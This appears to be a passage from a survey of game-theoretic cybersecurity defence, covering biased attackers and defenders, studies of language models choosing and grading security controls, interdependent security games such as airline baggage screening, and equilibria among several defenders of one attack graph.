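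In the numerical example, the threshold is 4. If the rates of discovery and repair are both 1, an attack succeeds half the time, and doubling both rates deters the attacker. But with a loss of 8 per unit of time, deterrence is worthwhile only if an extra unit of discovery costs 1 or less, or an extra unit of repair costs 0.25 or less. If discovery costs 1.5 and repair costs 2, the defender does best to buy a little of each and accept a one-in-three chance of a break-in. These numbers are illustrative, and a real defender would have trouble estimating *v* and *c* for an unknown attacker. A defender who overestimated the attacker's costs would stop just short of the threshold, where attacks are still profitable.

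### Biased attackers

All of these models assume that the attacker judges probabilities correctly, and Abdallah leaves biased attackers to future work. *Discovering Cognitive Biases in Cyber Attackers' Network Exploitation Activities*, introduced earlier, reports an experiment that looked for biases by having six employees of a cybersecurity company attack a simulated network three times each. In the first round, they chose the first or last of five listed machines about 60% of the time, compared with the 40% expected by chance. They chose the first of three usernames more than 70% of the time. They also chose an easy but unreliable script over a reliable tool that took more work about 77% of the time.

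Six people are too few for firm conclusions, and some of these choices may have been sensible. An attacker who wants to save effort could reasonably try the easy script first. Participants also favoured a file-transfer program they had just used, which the study counts as a bias towards recent experience, but that program was also the stealthier option.

Larger studies have produced similar findings. The paper describes the Tularosa study, a two-day exercise with 138 professional red teamers, in which researchers found signs of confirmation bias and of sensitivity to how a choice was worded. In other experiments, researchers significantly reduced the defender's losses by exploiting attackers' aversion to risk, and slowed attackers down by exploiting their reluctance to abandon a task they had already put work into. None of these results is an estimate of *α*, so they do not show whether attackers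 misjudge probabilities the way the models assume defenders do.

Against a defence built for the worst case, a biased attacker can do no better than a rational one, who picks the best path. Often the attacker's bias would make no difference. In the example with two equal routes and a budget of 4, a rational defender leaves both with a 0.135 chance of success, so it doesn't matter which one the attacker prefers. A biased defender has more to gain from the attacker's mistakes. In the game with two sites, an attacker with the same *α* as the defender would also see both sites as equally attractive, and might strike the well-protected one.

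A defender could plan around an attacker's known habit, but the gains may be small compared with the risk. Suppose an attacker picks the first of the two routes 70% of the time, whatever the defence. The best response is to spend 2.42 on that route and 1.58 on the other, which lowers the attacker's average chance of success from 0.135 to 0.124. If the attacker is instead rational, the chance rises to 0.207. The change therefore lowers the chance of a successful attack on average only if the defender is at least 86% sure of the habit. A decoy at the first or last address on a network could exploit the same kind of habit without reducing protection for any real machine.

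## Defence decisions by language models, and by people facing an automated attacker

In the student experiments, people divided a budget to defend against an attacker that followed a fixed rule. In *Structured but Fragile* (2026), Pasquale Malacaria and Yunxiao Zhang let language models choose the defences instead of people. In *Bounded Reasoning* (2026), Aref, Wei and Mandayam had people defend a small network against a program that learned as it attacked.

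### Language models choosing controls

Language models did poorly in earlier tests on security games. In *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders* (2025), a team of agents running GPT-4o-mini, a small model, scored about −2,547 on average when defending a simulated network, compared with −493 for a team trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by rewards). *Can LLMs effectively provide game-theoretic-based scenarios for cybersecurity?* (2025) found that models departed from game-theoretic predictions in two simple games.

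Malacaria and Zhang's task is closer to the budget problem. The defender buys controls, such as multi-factor authentication, whole or not at all. One control may protect several edges, and each has both a purchase cost and an operating burden, with a separate limit on each. The defender chooses a set of controls *s* to minimise

*R*(*s*) = the highest product of *p*ₑ(*s*) along any path to the target

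where *p*ₑ(*s*) is the chance that an attack on edge *e* succeeds. It starts at 1, and every control on the edge multiplies it by a number below 1. This is another Stackelberg game.

In a small example, an attacker can reach a database directly, through a router or through a workstation, and the defender can afford two of four controls. The two strongest, *c*₃ and *c*₄, each let only 10% of attacks through, but buying both would leave one route undefended. The best pair is therefore *c*₃ and *c*₁, which lets 40% through.

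The full study used seven graphs of 6 to 30 nodes, based on real kinds of attack such as ransomware and the theft of payment-card data. It tested each graph with three or four budgets, for a total of 27 cases. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok each chose controls for every case, and a specialised solver computed the optimum.

The models came close to the optimum on four graphs but fell clearly short of it on the other three. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, since the models did well on an industrial network with 15 nodes and 12 paths, and worse on a cloud system with 15 nodes and only 6 paths. They were still more consistent than two simple rules: buying the strongest controls first, or buying those that appear on the most edges.

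Part of the gap may arise because the models saw each control's effectiveness, and the confidence in that estimate, only as high, medium or low, while the solver used numbers. In the solver's figures, a control of medium effectiveness and high confidence lets 40% of attacks through, so two of them on one edge let 16% through. A single control of high effectiveness and medium confidence lets 20% through, so the pair is better, but the models couldn't work this out from the ratings alone.

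The models did better when they received numbers and could write a program. Malacaria and Zhang asked newer versions of some of the models to write code that solves the general problem, and ran it on 36 random graphs of 10 to 90 nodes. The programs found the best set of controls in every run that finished within 25 minutes. Eight of the 144 runs did not finish in that time, 7 of them with Gemini's program.

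### How models judge a defence

Malacaria and Zhang found that language models were fragile mostly when judging other defences. Four models (Grok 4.1, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, ChatGPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6) graded eight anonymous sets of controls in each case, on a scale equivalent to 1 to 6. Lower risk deserves a higher grade, so perfect grading would give a correlation of −1 between grade and computed risk. The correlation was −0.87 on the smallest graph but only −0.27 on the largest. Claude's choices of controls were closer to the optimum than any other model's, but received the lowest average grade of the four, apparently because they combined controls that looked weak individually.

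Labels also swayed the graders. One of the eight sets was deliberately poor, spending most of the budget to little effect. When Malacaria and Zhang labelled it "optimal defender", its average grade rose from 1.76 to 3.44, and it beat the true optimum in 26% of comparisons. When the instructions called for numerical scores and did not mention risk reduction, it beat the optimum in 71% of comparisons.

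Another test removed information from the instructions. The table shows the average grades.

| Set of controls | Full information | Control names hidden | Names and graph hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computed optimum | 4.8 | 4.8 | 4.3 |
| Chosen by the four models (average) | 4.5 | 4.6 | 4.1 |
| Strongest controls first | 3.6 | 3.8 | 5.4 |
| Controls on the most edges first | 3.9 | 3.9 | 2.9 |
| Deliberately poor | 1.8 | 1.8 | 2.4 |

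Hiding the names made little difference, so the graders were not simply rewarding familiar products. When the graph was hidden, they ranked the strongest-first rule highest, which is reasonable because they had little else to judge besides the strength of each control.

Outside knowledge influenced the graders in one case. With numerical scoring, they preferred a defence of payment terminals that included point-to-point encryption, which is widely recommended, although another defence covered the paths in the graph better. Malacaria and Zhang count this as an error, but in practice the preference could also mean that the graph leaves something out.

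The experiments varied the wording and labels only in the grading task, so they do not show that a model's own choice of controls is equally unstable. The results matter most to a manager who asks a model to compare vendors' proposals, where each vendor describes its own plan as the best.

### Are these human errors?

The models' known errors are mostly different from the students'. Many students spread their units evenly or favoured one end of the path. The graders instead relied on labels and, on larger graphs, undervalued combinations of controls that worked well together. Security professionals are also sensitive to wording, but Malacaria and Zhang did not give the task to people, so their study does not show whether a false label would mislead a human expert less. The study also cannot be used to estimate *α* for a language model, because the models that chose controls were not given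 any probabilities.

Evidence from simple gambles suggests that language models do not share human attitudes to risk. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) gave the same choices to 20 language models and 360 people. Among the leading models, those trained for step-by-step reasoning chose almost like a player who always maximises the expected payoff, with correlations of 0.86 to 1 with that player. The correlations for conversational models were below 0.5, and their answers changed with the order of the options and with whether the question described gains or losses. Neither group chose much like people, as the highest correlation between a leading model and the human participants was 0.42.

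A reasoning model given exact probabilities might therefore divide a budget much as a defender with an *α* of 1 would. But Ge and colleagues used only three basic pairs of gambles, whereas an attack graph requires multiplying probabilities along many paths.

### Reasoning about the opponent

Aref and colleagues designed their experiment around cognitive hierarchy, a theory of how far ahead people think in games. In a Nash equilibrium, every player predicts the others correctly. *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games* (Camerer, Ho and Chong, 2004) instead assumes that each player expects everyone else to reason fewer steps ahead. Level-0 players choose at random, level-1 players choose the best response to level 0, level-2 players choose the best response to a mixture of levels 0 and 1, and so on. Players' levels follow a Poisson distribution, and an average of about 1.5 steps fits the results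 of many experiments.

In their main example, everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two thirds of the average wins. Level-0 players choose at random and average 50, so a level-1 player picks 33. If players take 1.5 steps of reasoning on average, a level-2 player expects 40% of the others to be at level 0 and 60% at level 1, predicts an average of 40, and picks 27. In the only equilibrium, everyone picks 0, but real groups typically average between 20 and 35.

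### People against an attacker that learns

Aref and colleagues used a graph whose six nodes were weaknesses in a cloud system, each exposing a different amount of data. In each of 40 rounds, the defender chose one node to protect and the attacker chose one to attack. The attack succeeded unless they chose the same node. The score was the share of data that remained safe, averaged over the rounds.

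The attacker was a deep Q-network, a neural network that learns from rewards which action works best in each situation. To explore, it chose at random about two thirds of the time in the first ten rounds and 8% of the time in the last ten. Aref and colleagues treat it as level 0 because it learns from its own results without modelling the defender. They assign the human defender to level 1, but do not claim that participants reasoned this way.

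Eighty-three software and IT workers joined the experiment through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and the analysis covers the 80 who finished. Forty saw the possible payoffs and the result of each round. The other 40 also saw forecasts on the edges of the graph, based on the attacker's current behaviour. Two automated defenders, an ordinary deep Q-network and one that used the forecasts in its learning, each played the same game 40 times.

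People with forecasts protected 85.9% of the data on average, compared with 85.3% for people without them. The difference of 0.6 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval from −0.6 to 1.9, so it could easily be due to chance. With 40 people per group, the study could reliably detect only a fairly large effect, about three times the one observed. Workers also chose which version to play, so the groups may have differed from the start.

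Scores can't differ much, because the defender can lose at most one node per round. If both sides chose at random, 86.1% of the data would be safe on average, however it was distributed. If all six nodes were equally valuable, the forecasts' apparent benefit would be about one and a half fewer nodes lost over 40 rounds.

*Human-AI Collaboration in Cloud Security* (Aref, Wei and Mandayam, 2025) appears to describe the same experiment, with matching participant numbers and session times. It concluded that the forecasts improved data protection. The 2026 analysis adds the significance tests and does not support that conclusion.

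The automated defenders did better than both human groups in rounds 11 to 20, but the human groups did better in the last 20 rounds. In the final ten rounds, people with forecasts scored highest, followed by people without them, the program with forecasts and the ordinary program. The gaps were small and the scores overlapped widely, so Aref and colleagues treat this order as a description rather than a test.

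The clearest result is that participants were more likely to protect the same node again after a successful defence than after a failed one. After a success, they did so 36% of the time with forecasts and 27% without. After a failure, they did so 13% of the time with forecasts and 8% without. Choosing at random would give 17%. The overall difference between success and failure was about 21 percentage points, far too large to be chance. The automated defenders showed no similar pattern.

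Aref and colleagues consider this consistent with prospect theory, because a painful loss could discourage people from returning to a node. They acknowledge that a simple habit of repeating what worked and changing what didn't would look the same. Moving after a failure could also be sensible if the attacker tends to repeat itself, because the defender has learned that it went somewhere else.

### Beliefs about the attacker or perception of risk

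Cognitive hierarchy and probability weighting describe different mistakes by a defender. A level-2 defender can be wrong about what the attacker will do even when it judges every probability correctly. A biased defender in Abdallah's models knows that the attacker will strike wherever the expected loss is greatest, but misjudges how large that loss is.

The two mistakes can produce the same spending. In the earlier game, with two sites worth 1 and 0.5 and a budget of 10, a rational defender spends 5.35 on the first site and 4.65 on the second. A level-1 attacker, who expects a random defence, would strike the more valuable site. A level-2 defender who expects 60% of attackers to do this, and the rest to choose at random, would spend 6.04 and 3.96. A defender with correct beliefs about the attacker but an *α* of about 0.62 would spend the same amounts. In both cases, an attacker who sees the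 defence strikes the less valuable site, and the expected loss is twice that under the rational plan.

A level-1 defender in this game, who expects a random attacker, spends exactly as a rational defender does. In *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, Zhang and Sarkar (2026) note that the same problem arises in many games, where players at different levels choose the same action and so their actions cannot reveal how they reasoned. They built games in which each level up to at least 9 leads to a different action, and tested four language models on them. The models were accurate when told the opponent's level, but much less accurate when they had to infer it from past moves. Their errors came from misjudging the number of reasoning steps, not from miscalculating the best response. A language model defending a network could therefore understand the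 attack graph well but misjudge how the attacker reasons.

An experiment could separate the two explanations by giving the same people both the game with two sites and the earlier graph with two branches between shared edges. On the graph, a defender who judges probabilities correctly and thinks the attacker might take either branch should spend everything on the shared edges, however likely each branch is. A defender who misjudges probabilities with an *α* of 0.62 would put about 1.5 of 6 units on the branches. Overprotecting the valuable site but spending nothing on the branches would therefore suggest mistaken beliefs about the attacker. The experiment would still need a check for naive diversification, such as a useless cross-edge.

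Researchers could also ask defenders where they expect the attack. In *Testing Cognitive Hierarchy Assumptions*, Fragiadakis, Kovaliukaite and Rojo Arjona (2017) had one group play games and another predict what the first would do. The predictions often included some naive players and some who respond to them, much as cognitive hierarchy theory assumes. Rutström and Wilcox (2008) showed in *Stated Beliefs Versus Inferred Beliefs* that asking people for their beliefs during a repeated game can change how they play. Using separate groups avoids this problem, but it can't link a defender's beliefs to that defender's spending. A security experiment might instead ask each defender after the last round where they had expected the attack.

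### What the studies leave out of a real budget

Malacaria and Zhang's optimum depends on assumed figures for how well each control works, and they stress that nobody can observe the true figures. A language model that matches the optimum has solved the stated problem, but the controls it chose might still fail against a real attacker.

In Aref and colleagues' game, participants protected one node at a time instead of dividing a budget. The attacker could strike any node without first taking another, so the game did not test whether people find the edges that every attack must cross. Participants made a decision roughly every ten seconds, saw the result at once, and earned $3 to $5 in total, whereas a security manager may commit money for a year and never learn whether it prevented an attack.

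Aref and colleagues propose a larger study with professional security analysts, random assignment and about 175 people per group. This study would give a better estimate of whether forecasts help, but testing how analysts spend money would require a task with a budget and security controls at different prices.

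## Interdependent security when each defender guards one node

In the experiments described so far, a single person or program defended the whole network. When several organisations share a risk, each has to consider how well the others will protect themselves. Economists began to study this problem closely in the early 2000s, using games without an attack graph. In these games, each defender guards one point, such as a firm or a computer, and decides only how much to protect it. Part of the risk to each defender comes from the others.

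### Two airlines and a transferred bag

*Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2002) starts with airlines that transfer luggage to one another. The bomb that destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie in 1988 was in a bag that started in Malta and changed planes at Frankfurt and London, where nobody inspected it. An airline that screens its own passengers' bags can still lose a plane because another airline does not screen its passengers' bags.

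In their numerical example, losing a plane costs 1,000. An airline without screening has a 0.2 chance of loading a bomb that destroys its own plane, and a 0.1 chance of passing one to the other airline. Screening costs 185 and removes both risks, but not the risk from the other airline's bags. The table gives the expected costs, airline 1's first.

| | Airline 2 screens | Airline 2 does not screen |
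|---|---|---|
| **Airline 1 screens** | 185, 185 | 285, 200 |
| **Airline 1 does not screen** | 200, 285 | 280, 280 |

If airline 2 screens, screening saves airline 1 an expected loss of 200, more than the 185 it costs. If airline 2 does not screen, there is a 10% chance that a bomb from airline 2 will destroy airline 1's plane anyway. Screening then saves airline 1 only 90% of the 200, or 180, which is less than it costs. So there are two equilibria: both airlines screen and pay 185 each, or neither screens and each faces an expected loss of 280.

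In the earlier example of two utilities and a shared vendor, neither utility would pay for vendor checks, whatever the other did. The airlines would face the same kind of dilemma if screening cost between 200 and 280. At a cost of 185 their problem is easier, because each will screen, and keep screening, as long as it is confident that the other will.

This result depends on the assumption that a plane can be lost only once. If every breach caused a separate loss of 1,000, screening would save 200 whatever the other airline did. That matters for computer security, where a second breach often adds to the damage of the first.

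The number of defenders also matters, but its effect depends on how the risk spreads. A dangerous bag can reach only one other airline, so with ten airlines and the same probabilities, screening is still worth 181 to an airline when none of the others screen. A virus on one computer can infect all the rest, so when no other computer is protected, protection is worth only 77 to an owner with ten computers in the network and about 1 with 50. With either number, it would be worth 200 if all the other computers were protected.

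### Tipping

Sometimes a few defenders can move everyone from the bad equilibrium to the good one. Economists call this tipping. A second paper with the main title *Interdependent Security* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2004) gives an example with three airlines, where a lost plane again costs 1,000.

Airlines 1 and 2 each have a 0.1 chance of losing a plane to a bomb in their own bags, and a 0.1 chance of passing a bomb to each of the other airlines. Airline 3 is more dangerous, with chances of 0.2 and 0.3 respectively. Screening costs 85 for airlines 1 and 2, and 200 for airline 3.

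If nobody else screens, airline 1's plane survives the other airlines' bags with probability 0.9 × 0.7, or 0.63. Screening its own bags is therefore worth 63, less than the 85 it costs. If airline 3 starts to screen, the value rises to 90, and airlines 1 and 2 both screen as well. Their expected costs fall from 433 to 85 each, and airline 3's fall from 352 to 200.

Airline 3 would not start screening on its own, because screening is worth only 162 to it while the others do not screen, which is 38 less than it costs. Someone would have to require it to screen or cover the difference, and the other two airlines could profitably cover it themselves.

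Tipping can also happen in stages. If airline 2's screening cost were 95 instead of 85, only airline 1 would at first start screening in response to airline 3's decision. Airline 1's screening would then raise the value of screening for airline 2 to 100, and airline 2 would follow. Heal and Kunreuther call this cascading.

The smallest group able to tip the others isn't always the cheapest to persuade, though they conclude that it is. Suppose screening costs 75 each for airlines 1 and 2 and 199 for airline 3. Airline 3 could still tip the others by itself, but persuading it would cost 37. Persuading airlines 1 and 2 would cost 12 each, or 24 in total, and airline 3 would then follow.

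Tipping can occur only if one defender's protection gives the others more reason to protect themselves. Vaccination usually has the opposite effect. A fully effective vaccine protects people from everyone else's infections as well as their own exposure, so each person gains less from it as more of the others get vaccinated. Heal and Kunreuther show that tipping can't occur in that case.

### Total effort, weakest link and best shot

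Defenders are tempted to free-ride when other people's protection makes their own less necessary. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* distinguishes three cases and illustrates them with a city wall. Under *total effort*, the wall's strength depends on the sum of everyone's work. Under *weakest link*, the wall varies in height and only its lowest point matters. Under *best shot*, the city has several walls and only the highest matters.

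An invented example shows how the cases differ. A secure system is worth 20 to firm A and 10 to firm B. Each unit of effort costs 1, and an effective effort of *F* leaves a chance of failure of exp(−*F*). If each firm were alone, A would stop at an effort of 3.00 and B at 2.30, because any further effort would cost more than the expected loss it prevented.

| Security depends on | Effort at equilibrium | Chance of failure | Best joint plan | Chance of failure |
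|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total effort | A 3.00, B 0 | 5% | 3.40 in total | 3.3% |
| Weakest link | Equal, anywhere from 0 to 2.30 | 10% at best | 2.71 each | 6.7% |
| Best shot | A 3.00, B 0; or A 0, B 2.30 | 5% or 10% | 3.40 by one firm | 3.3% |

Under total effort, B free-rides completely. Varian shows that the firm with the highest ratio of benefit to cost provides all the effort, unless there is a tie. Total effort is too low because that firm ignores the benefit to the others. It may also be the wrong firm to do the work, since another firm may be able to provide security more cheaply.

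Neither firm can free-ride under weakest link, because cutting its effort below the other's lowers its own security. The difficulty is coordination, as with the two airlines, because neither firm gains by exceeding the other's effort and they can get stuck at any common level up to 2.30. Varian considers the highest of these levels the natural outcome, since both firms prefer it. If the firms were identical, it would also be the social optimum.

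Under best shot, only one firm makes an effort. Varian treats this case as equivalent to total effort, in which the firm with the highest ratio of benefit to cost makes the effort. But the example has a second equilibrium, in which B makes the effort and A free-rides. Once B has provided 2.30, A's effort counts only if it exceeds that level. Spending 3.00 would raise A's expected benefit from 18 to 19, a gain smaller than the cost.

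When security costs differ between firms, adding firms makes a total-effort system more reliable, because the group is more likely to include a firm with low costs, but it makes a weakest-link system less reliable, because the group is also more likely to include one with high costs.

Real defenders often free-ride only in part, because a neighbour's protection is worth less to them than their own. In one of the models in *BRAID* (Nowrouzi, Zuo and colleagues, 2026), a firm that would spend 1 unit alone spends two thirds of a unit if it has one identical neighbour and half of the neighbour's spending counts towards its own security. Finding the equilibrium of a large network can take hundreds of rounds in which each firm responds to the others. Nowrouzi and colleagues trained a neural network to predict the equilibrium in one step, up to 43 times faster and with an error below 2%. Errors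 were larger, at 11% to 31%, for predictions of how spending changes when a link gets stronger.

Defenders free ride less when they expect less from one another, so pessimism can leave them all better off. *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests* (2026) includes a game in which two players are both safe if either one's protection works. Suppose safety is worth 1 to each player, and a measure that works with probability *x* costs *x*². At equilibrium, each player counts on the other's protection, chooses *x* = 1/3 and gets a payoff of 0.44. If each instead prepares for the worst case, in which the other does nothing, both choose *x* = 1/2 and get 0.50.

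### When defenders misjudge the probabilities

Hota and Sundaram added probability weighting to Varian's three cases, first in *Interdependent Security Games under Behavioral Probability Weighting*, which studies groups in which everyone affects everyone else. Their 2018 journal article uses the network model described earlier, in which only direct neighbours affect one another's risk. An investment runs from 0 (no protection) to 1 (full protection). The chance of a successful attack on a node is 1 minus the average, lowest or highest investment among the node and its neighbours, depending on the case.

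Under total effort, a node with two neighbours can lower its own risk by at most a third, and one with four neighbours by at most a fifth. A rational defender invests fully if this reduction is worth the cost and otherwise invests nothing, whatever the neighbours do. A biased defender takes the neighbours' investment into account. It invests something when a successful attack is almost certain, because the weighting curve is steep there. Once neighbours have brought the risk down to the flatter part of the curve, further investment looks less useful, so the defender free-rides on them.

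Hota and Sundaram compare two networks of six nodes in which full protection costs 30% of the loss from an attack. The table gives the true chance of a successful attack at equilibrium. For biased defenders, it uses the equilibrium in which everyone invests the same intermediate amount.

| Neighbours per node | *α* = 1 | *α* = 0.8 | *α* = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.96 | 0.93 |

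Bias makes the sparser network much less safe and the denser one slightly safer. Hota and Sundaram proved that this reversal holds generally on networks where every node has the same number of neighbours. A stronger bias improves security at this equilibrium if there are enough connections and worsens it if there are few. Hota's doctoral thesis, *Impacts of Game-Theoretic and Behavioral Decision-Making on the Robustness and Security*, also identifies conditions under which bias improves security against infections that spread through a network.

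Biased defenders can also have a second equilibrium, in which everyone is fully protected. In the sparser network, a defender whose neighbours invest fully could save 30% of the loss by investing nothing, but would then face a one-in-three chance of a successful attack. With *α* at 0.4, the defender perceives that chance as 35% and keeps investing. Biased defenders on this network could be as safe as rational ones or far less safe, depending on which equilibrium they reach.

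The shape of the network matters under total effort because nodes with few neighbours have more influence over their own risk. In an example with ten nodes and an *α* of 0.6, the five nodes at the edge each invested 0.41, one other node invested 0.14, and the remaining four invested nothing. Rational defenders at the edge would have invested fully. For a given average number of connections per node, worst-case risk is highest when every node has the same number. A star, in which every outer node connects only to a central one, has the lowest upper limit on average risk of any connected network.

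The other two cases depend on how much a defender would invest alone. If full protection costs 90% of the loss, a rational defender buys all of it, but one with an *α* of 0.5 buys only 17%. If it costs 120% of the loss, a rational defender buys none, while the biased one still buys 11% and spends more than the true reduction in risk is worth.

In the weakest-link game, all nodes of a connected network invest the same amount at equilibrium, and the network's shape makes no difference. When full protection costs 90% of the loss, rational defenders can settle at any common level from 0 to 1, but biased defenders with an *α* of 0.5 can settle only between 0 and 0.17. At 120%, the only equilibrium for rational defenders is no investment, while the biased ones can settle at any level up to 0.11. If protection is cheap enough, biased defenders can also settle close to full protection, but not at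 levels in between. Hota and Sundaram conclude that bias prevents an equilibrium with no investment in this case, but their own proposition allows one, since a defender gains nothing by investing if everyone else invests nothing.

Under best shot, no two investing nodes are neighbours, and every node that doesn't invest has a neighbour that does. This holds for biased defenders and for rational ones who find protection worth buying, so bias changes how much the investors spend but not which sets of nodes can invest. The network determines how many such sets there are. In a star with ten nodes, either the centre invests and the nine outer nodes free-ride, or the reverse. Both give the same security, but the second costs nine times as much. Bias does rule out a completely unprotected network, because some defenders buy a little protection even when it costs more than it is worth.

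### Routes, targets and other people's assets

None of these games includes an attacker who plans a route. Hota and Sundaram acknowledge that the star does well only because risk depends on average investment in a neighbourhood. An intruder who took over the centre of a real star-shaped network could move on to every other node. These games also have no min-cut for a defender to protect.

When attackers choose their targets, one defender's spending can put the others at more risk instead of less. Kunreuther and Heal give the example of a visible burglar alarm, which sends the burglar to another house. In *The Adversarial Discount* (2026), an attacker strikes whichever defender offers the highest expected gain, so each defender's spending pushes attacks towards the others, and all of them spend too much. Heal and Kunreuther note that this displacement of attacks can also make tipping easier,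 because a firm that stays unprotected becomes a more likely target as others invest.

Defenders in these games also cannot spend money on one another's assets. Airline 1 would save 348 if airline 3's screening tipped the group, but in the basic game it cannot install scanners at airline 3. *Cooperative Security Against Interdependent Risks* (Gopalakrishnan and Sankaranarayanan, 2023) lets firms either secure their own links with partners or work together to remove a risk at its source. The best plan for the whole network is easy to compute, but firms also have to agree on how to share its cost. When all firms face the same costs, the paper's proposed sharing rule always works if the network has no sufficiently dense clusters of partners, but the rule can be impossible to apply if such clusters exist.

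In games on attack graphs, by contrast, each defender can own several assets, and some versions let defenders pay to protect edges that lead to another defender's assets. These games combine Varian's total-effort and weakest-link cases, because protection adds up along each path but the target is only as safe as its weakest path.

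## Equilibria among several defenders of one attack graph

When several organisations own parts of one attack graph, each can lower its risk by spending on its own edges or on edges that lead to someone else's assets. This game always has a pure Nash equilibrium, even if the defenders misjudge probabilities, but it can have many. One defender's bias can make another safer or less safe.

### Separate budgets and shared edges

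Abdallah and colleagues give each defender *k* a set of assets, a budget *B*ₖ and a weighting parameter *α*ₖ. The protection of an edge depends on the defenders' total spending on it. Defender *k* minimises the perceived cost defined earlier, counting only the assets whose loss costs defender *k* money. Two defenders can both lose money when the same asset is compromised, as the two utilities do with their corporate network.

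Each defender in this game knows what the others have spent, but may misjudge how much protection the spending provides. In *BASCPS*, Abdallah and colleagues argue that Nash equilibrium still makes sense for such defenders, because someone who misjudges probabilities can still reason well about what others will do.

A company can seldom upgrade another company's firewall, but it can influence a supplier that both of them use. Hota and colleagues suggest that a company could use the model to see how much the supplier's weaknesses matter, and so decide whether to write security requirements into the supplier's contract.

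### Why a pure equilibrium exists

The existence proof uses a theorem from Rosen (1965), in *Existence and Uniqueness of Equilibrium Points for Concave N-Person Games*. When players minimise costs, the theorem requires three things:

- The average of any two plans that a defender can afford must also be affordable, and the set of affordable plans must be compact, which means that it is bounded and includes its own boundary. A fixed budget that a defender can divide in any way meets both requirements.
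- Costs must change continuously as anyone's spending changes.
- Each defender's cost must be convex in that defender's own spending, whatever the others do. Earlier sections explained why this holds for a single defender. Other people's money only gives some edges a head start, so the cost remains convex.

These conditions are enough because they allow Kakutani's fixed-point theorem to be applied to the defenders' best responses. Since costs are convex, any weighted average of two best responses to the other defenders' plans is also a best response. The theorem then guarantees that there is a combination of plans in which each defender's plan is a best response to the others, which is a pure Nash equilibrium.

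The first condition fails when defenders must buy protection in full or not at all. Such a game may still have a pure equilibrium, as the airlines' game did, but this theorem doesn't guarantee one.

The theorem also doesn't provide a way to find the equilibrium. In *The Computational Complexity of Multi-player Concave Games and Kakutani Fixed Points*, Papadimitriou, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Zampetakis (2022) proved that finding even an approximate equilibrium is PPAD-complete for the whole class of games that Rosen's theorem covers. PPAD-complete problems are the hardest in PPAD, a class of problems that always have a solution, and no known method solves them quickly in every case. Attack-graph games are a small part of Rosen's class and may be easier, so the result doesn't show that they are hard. It does mean that a fast method would have to use something specific to attack graphs.

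### Finding an equilibrium by taking turns

In practice, researchers use best-response dynamics to look for an equilibrium. They choose a starting plan for each defender, then take the defenders in turn, using the convex programme described earlier to compute each one's best response to the others' current plans. They repeat this until no plan changes. If the process stops, the plans are an equilibrium, because each is a best response to the others.

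None of these papers proves that the process always stops. Hota and colleagues found that it converged in all their experiments with rational defenders, and they explain why a proof is difficult. A defender's cost has kinks where the attacker's best path changes, so methods that require a smooth cost function do not apply. In the convex programme, each defender's constraints also depend on the other defenders' spending. This makes the game a generalised Nash equilibrium problem, and few general convergence results exist for such problems.

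In *MORSHED*, Abdallah and colleagues state that best-response dynamics converge to a Nash equilibrium, but the paper they cite for this, by Hota and colleagues, lists convergence as an open question. Researchers have proved that an equilibrium exists but have only observed convergence in simulations.

Whether defenders take turns or move at the same time can also matter. Suppose two defenders both lose money if a target falls, two separate one-edge routes lead to it, and each defender has 2 units. Both start with everything on the first route. If they take turns, one moves its 2 units to the second route, which gives an equilibrium. If they revise their plans at the same time, both move everything to the second route, leaving the first undefended. They then both move back, and the cycle repeats forever. This happens whatever their *α*. Two companies that set their annual budgets in the same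 month, each looking at what the other did last year, could make the same mistake.

Taking turns works in this example because the defenders share a single loss, so any move that helps one also helps the other. In general, a defender may withdraw money from an edge that another defender relies on. The total loss can then rise from one step to the next, which rules out the simplest convergence proof, where the total loss never rises.

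### Two defenders who prefer different equilibria

Abdallah and colleagues give an example with two biased defenders, both with an *α* of 0.5. Defender 1 owns *v*₄, which an attacker can reach from the source *s* through either *v*₁ or *v*₃. Defender 2 owns *v*₅, which the attacker can reach from *v*₄, or from *v*₁ through *v*₂. Each of these two assets is worth 1. Defender 1 has a budget of 16 and defender 2 has 12.

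The researchers ran best-response dynamics from different starting plans for defender 1 and reached two different equilibria. The table gives the spending in each equilibrium, which Abdallah also reports in the thesis.

| Edge | First equilibrium: defender 1 | Defender 2 | Second equilibrium: defender 1 | Defender 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *s* to *v*₁ | 4 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| *s* to *v*₃ | 4 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
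| *v*₁ to *v*₄ | 4 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| *v*₃ to *v*₄ | 4 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| *v*₁ to *v*₂ | 0 | 4 | 0 | 3.14 |
| *v*₂ to *v*₅ | 0 | 4 | 0 | 3.14 |
| *v*₄ to *v*₅ | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.72 |
| **True cost** | exp(−8) | exp(−12) | exp(−10) | exp(−11.28) |

In the second equilibrium, defender 2 puts 4 units on the edge from *s* to *v*₁, which lies on paths to both assets. Defender 1 needs only 1 unit there and can move the other 3 elsewhere. As a result, defender 1's true cost is about a seventh of what it is in the first equilibrium, while defender 2's is twice as high. Defender 1 therefore prefers the second equilibrium and defender 2 prefers the first, whether they compare true or perceived costs. The total true cost is about 0.00034 in the first equilibrium and 0.00006 in the second, so a planner minimizing that total would also prefer the second.

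There can be several equilibria even though each biased defender has only one best response to any given investment by the other, because that response changes with the other's investment. If defender 1 puts 4 units on each of the first four edges, defender 2 adds nothing to them. But if defender 1 puts only 1 unit on the edge from *s* to *v*₁, that edge looks weak to defender 2, who adds 4.

The example has infinitely many equilibria, because defender 2 can contribute any amount from 0 to somewhat more than 4 to that edge. If defender 2 contributes 2 units, for instance, defender 1 puts 2.5 units there and 4.5 on each of the next three edges, and the true costs are exp(−9) and about exp(−11.7).

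The two airlines in the previous section both preferred the equilibrium in which they screened bags, so each only needed confidence that the other would screen. The two defenders here want different outcomes, and whichever commits first to spending little on the shared edge can leave more of the cost to the other.

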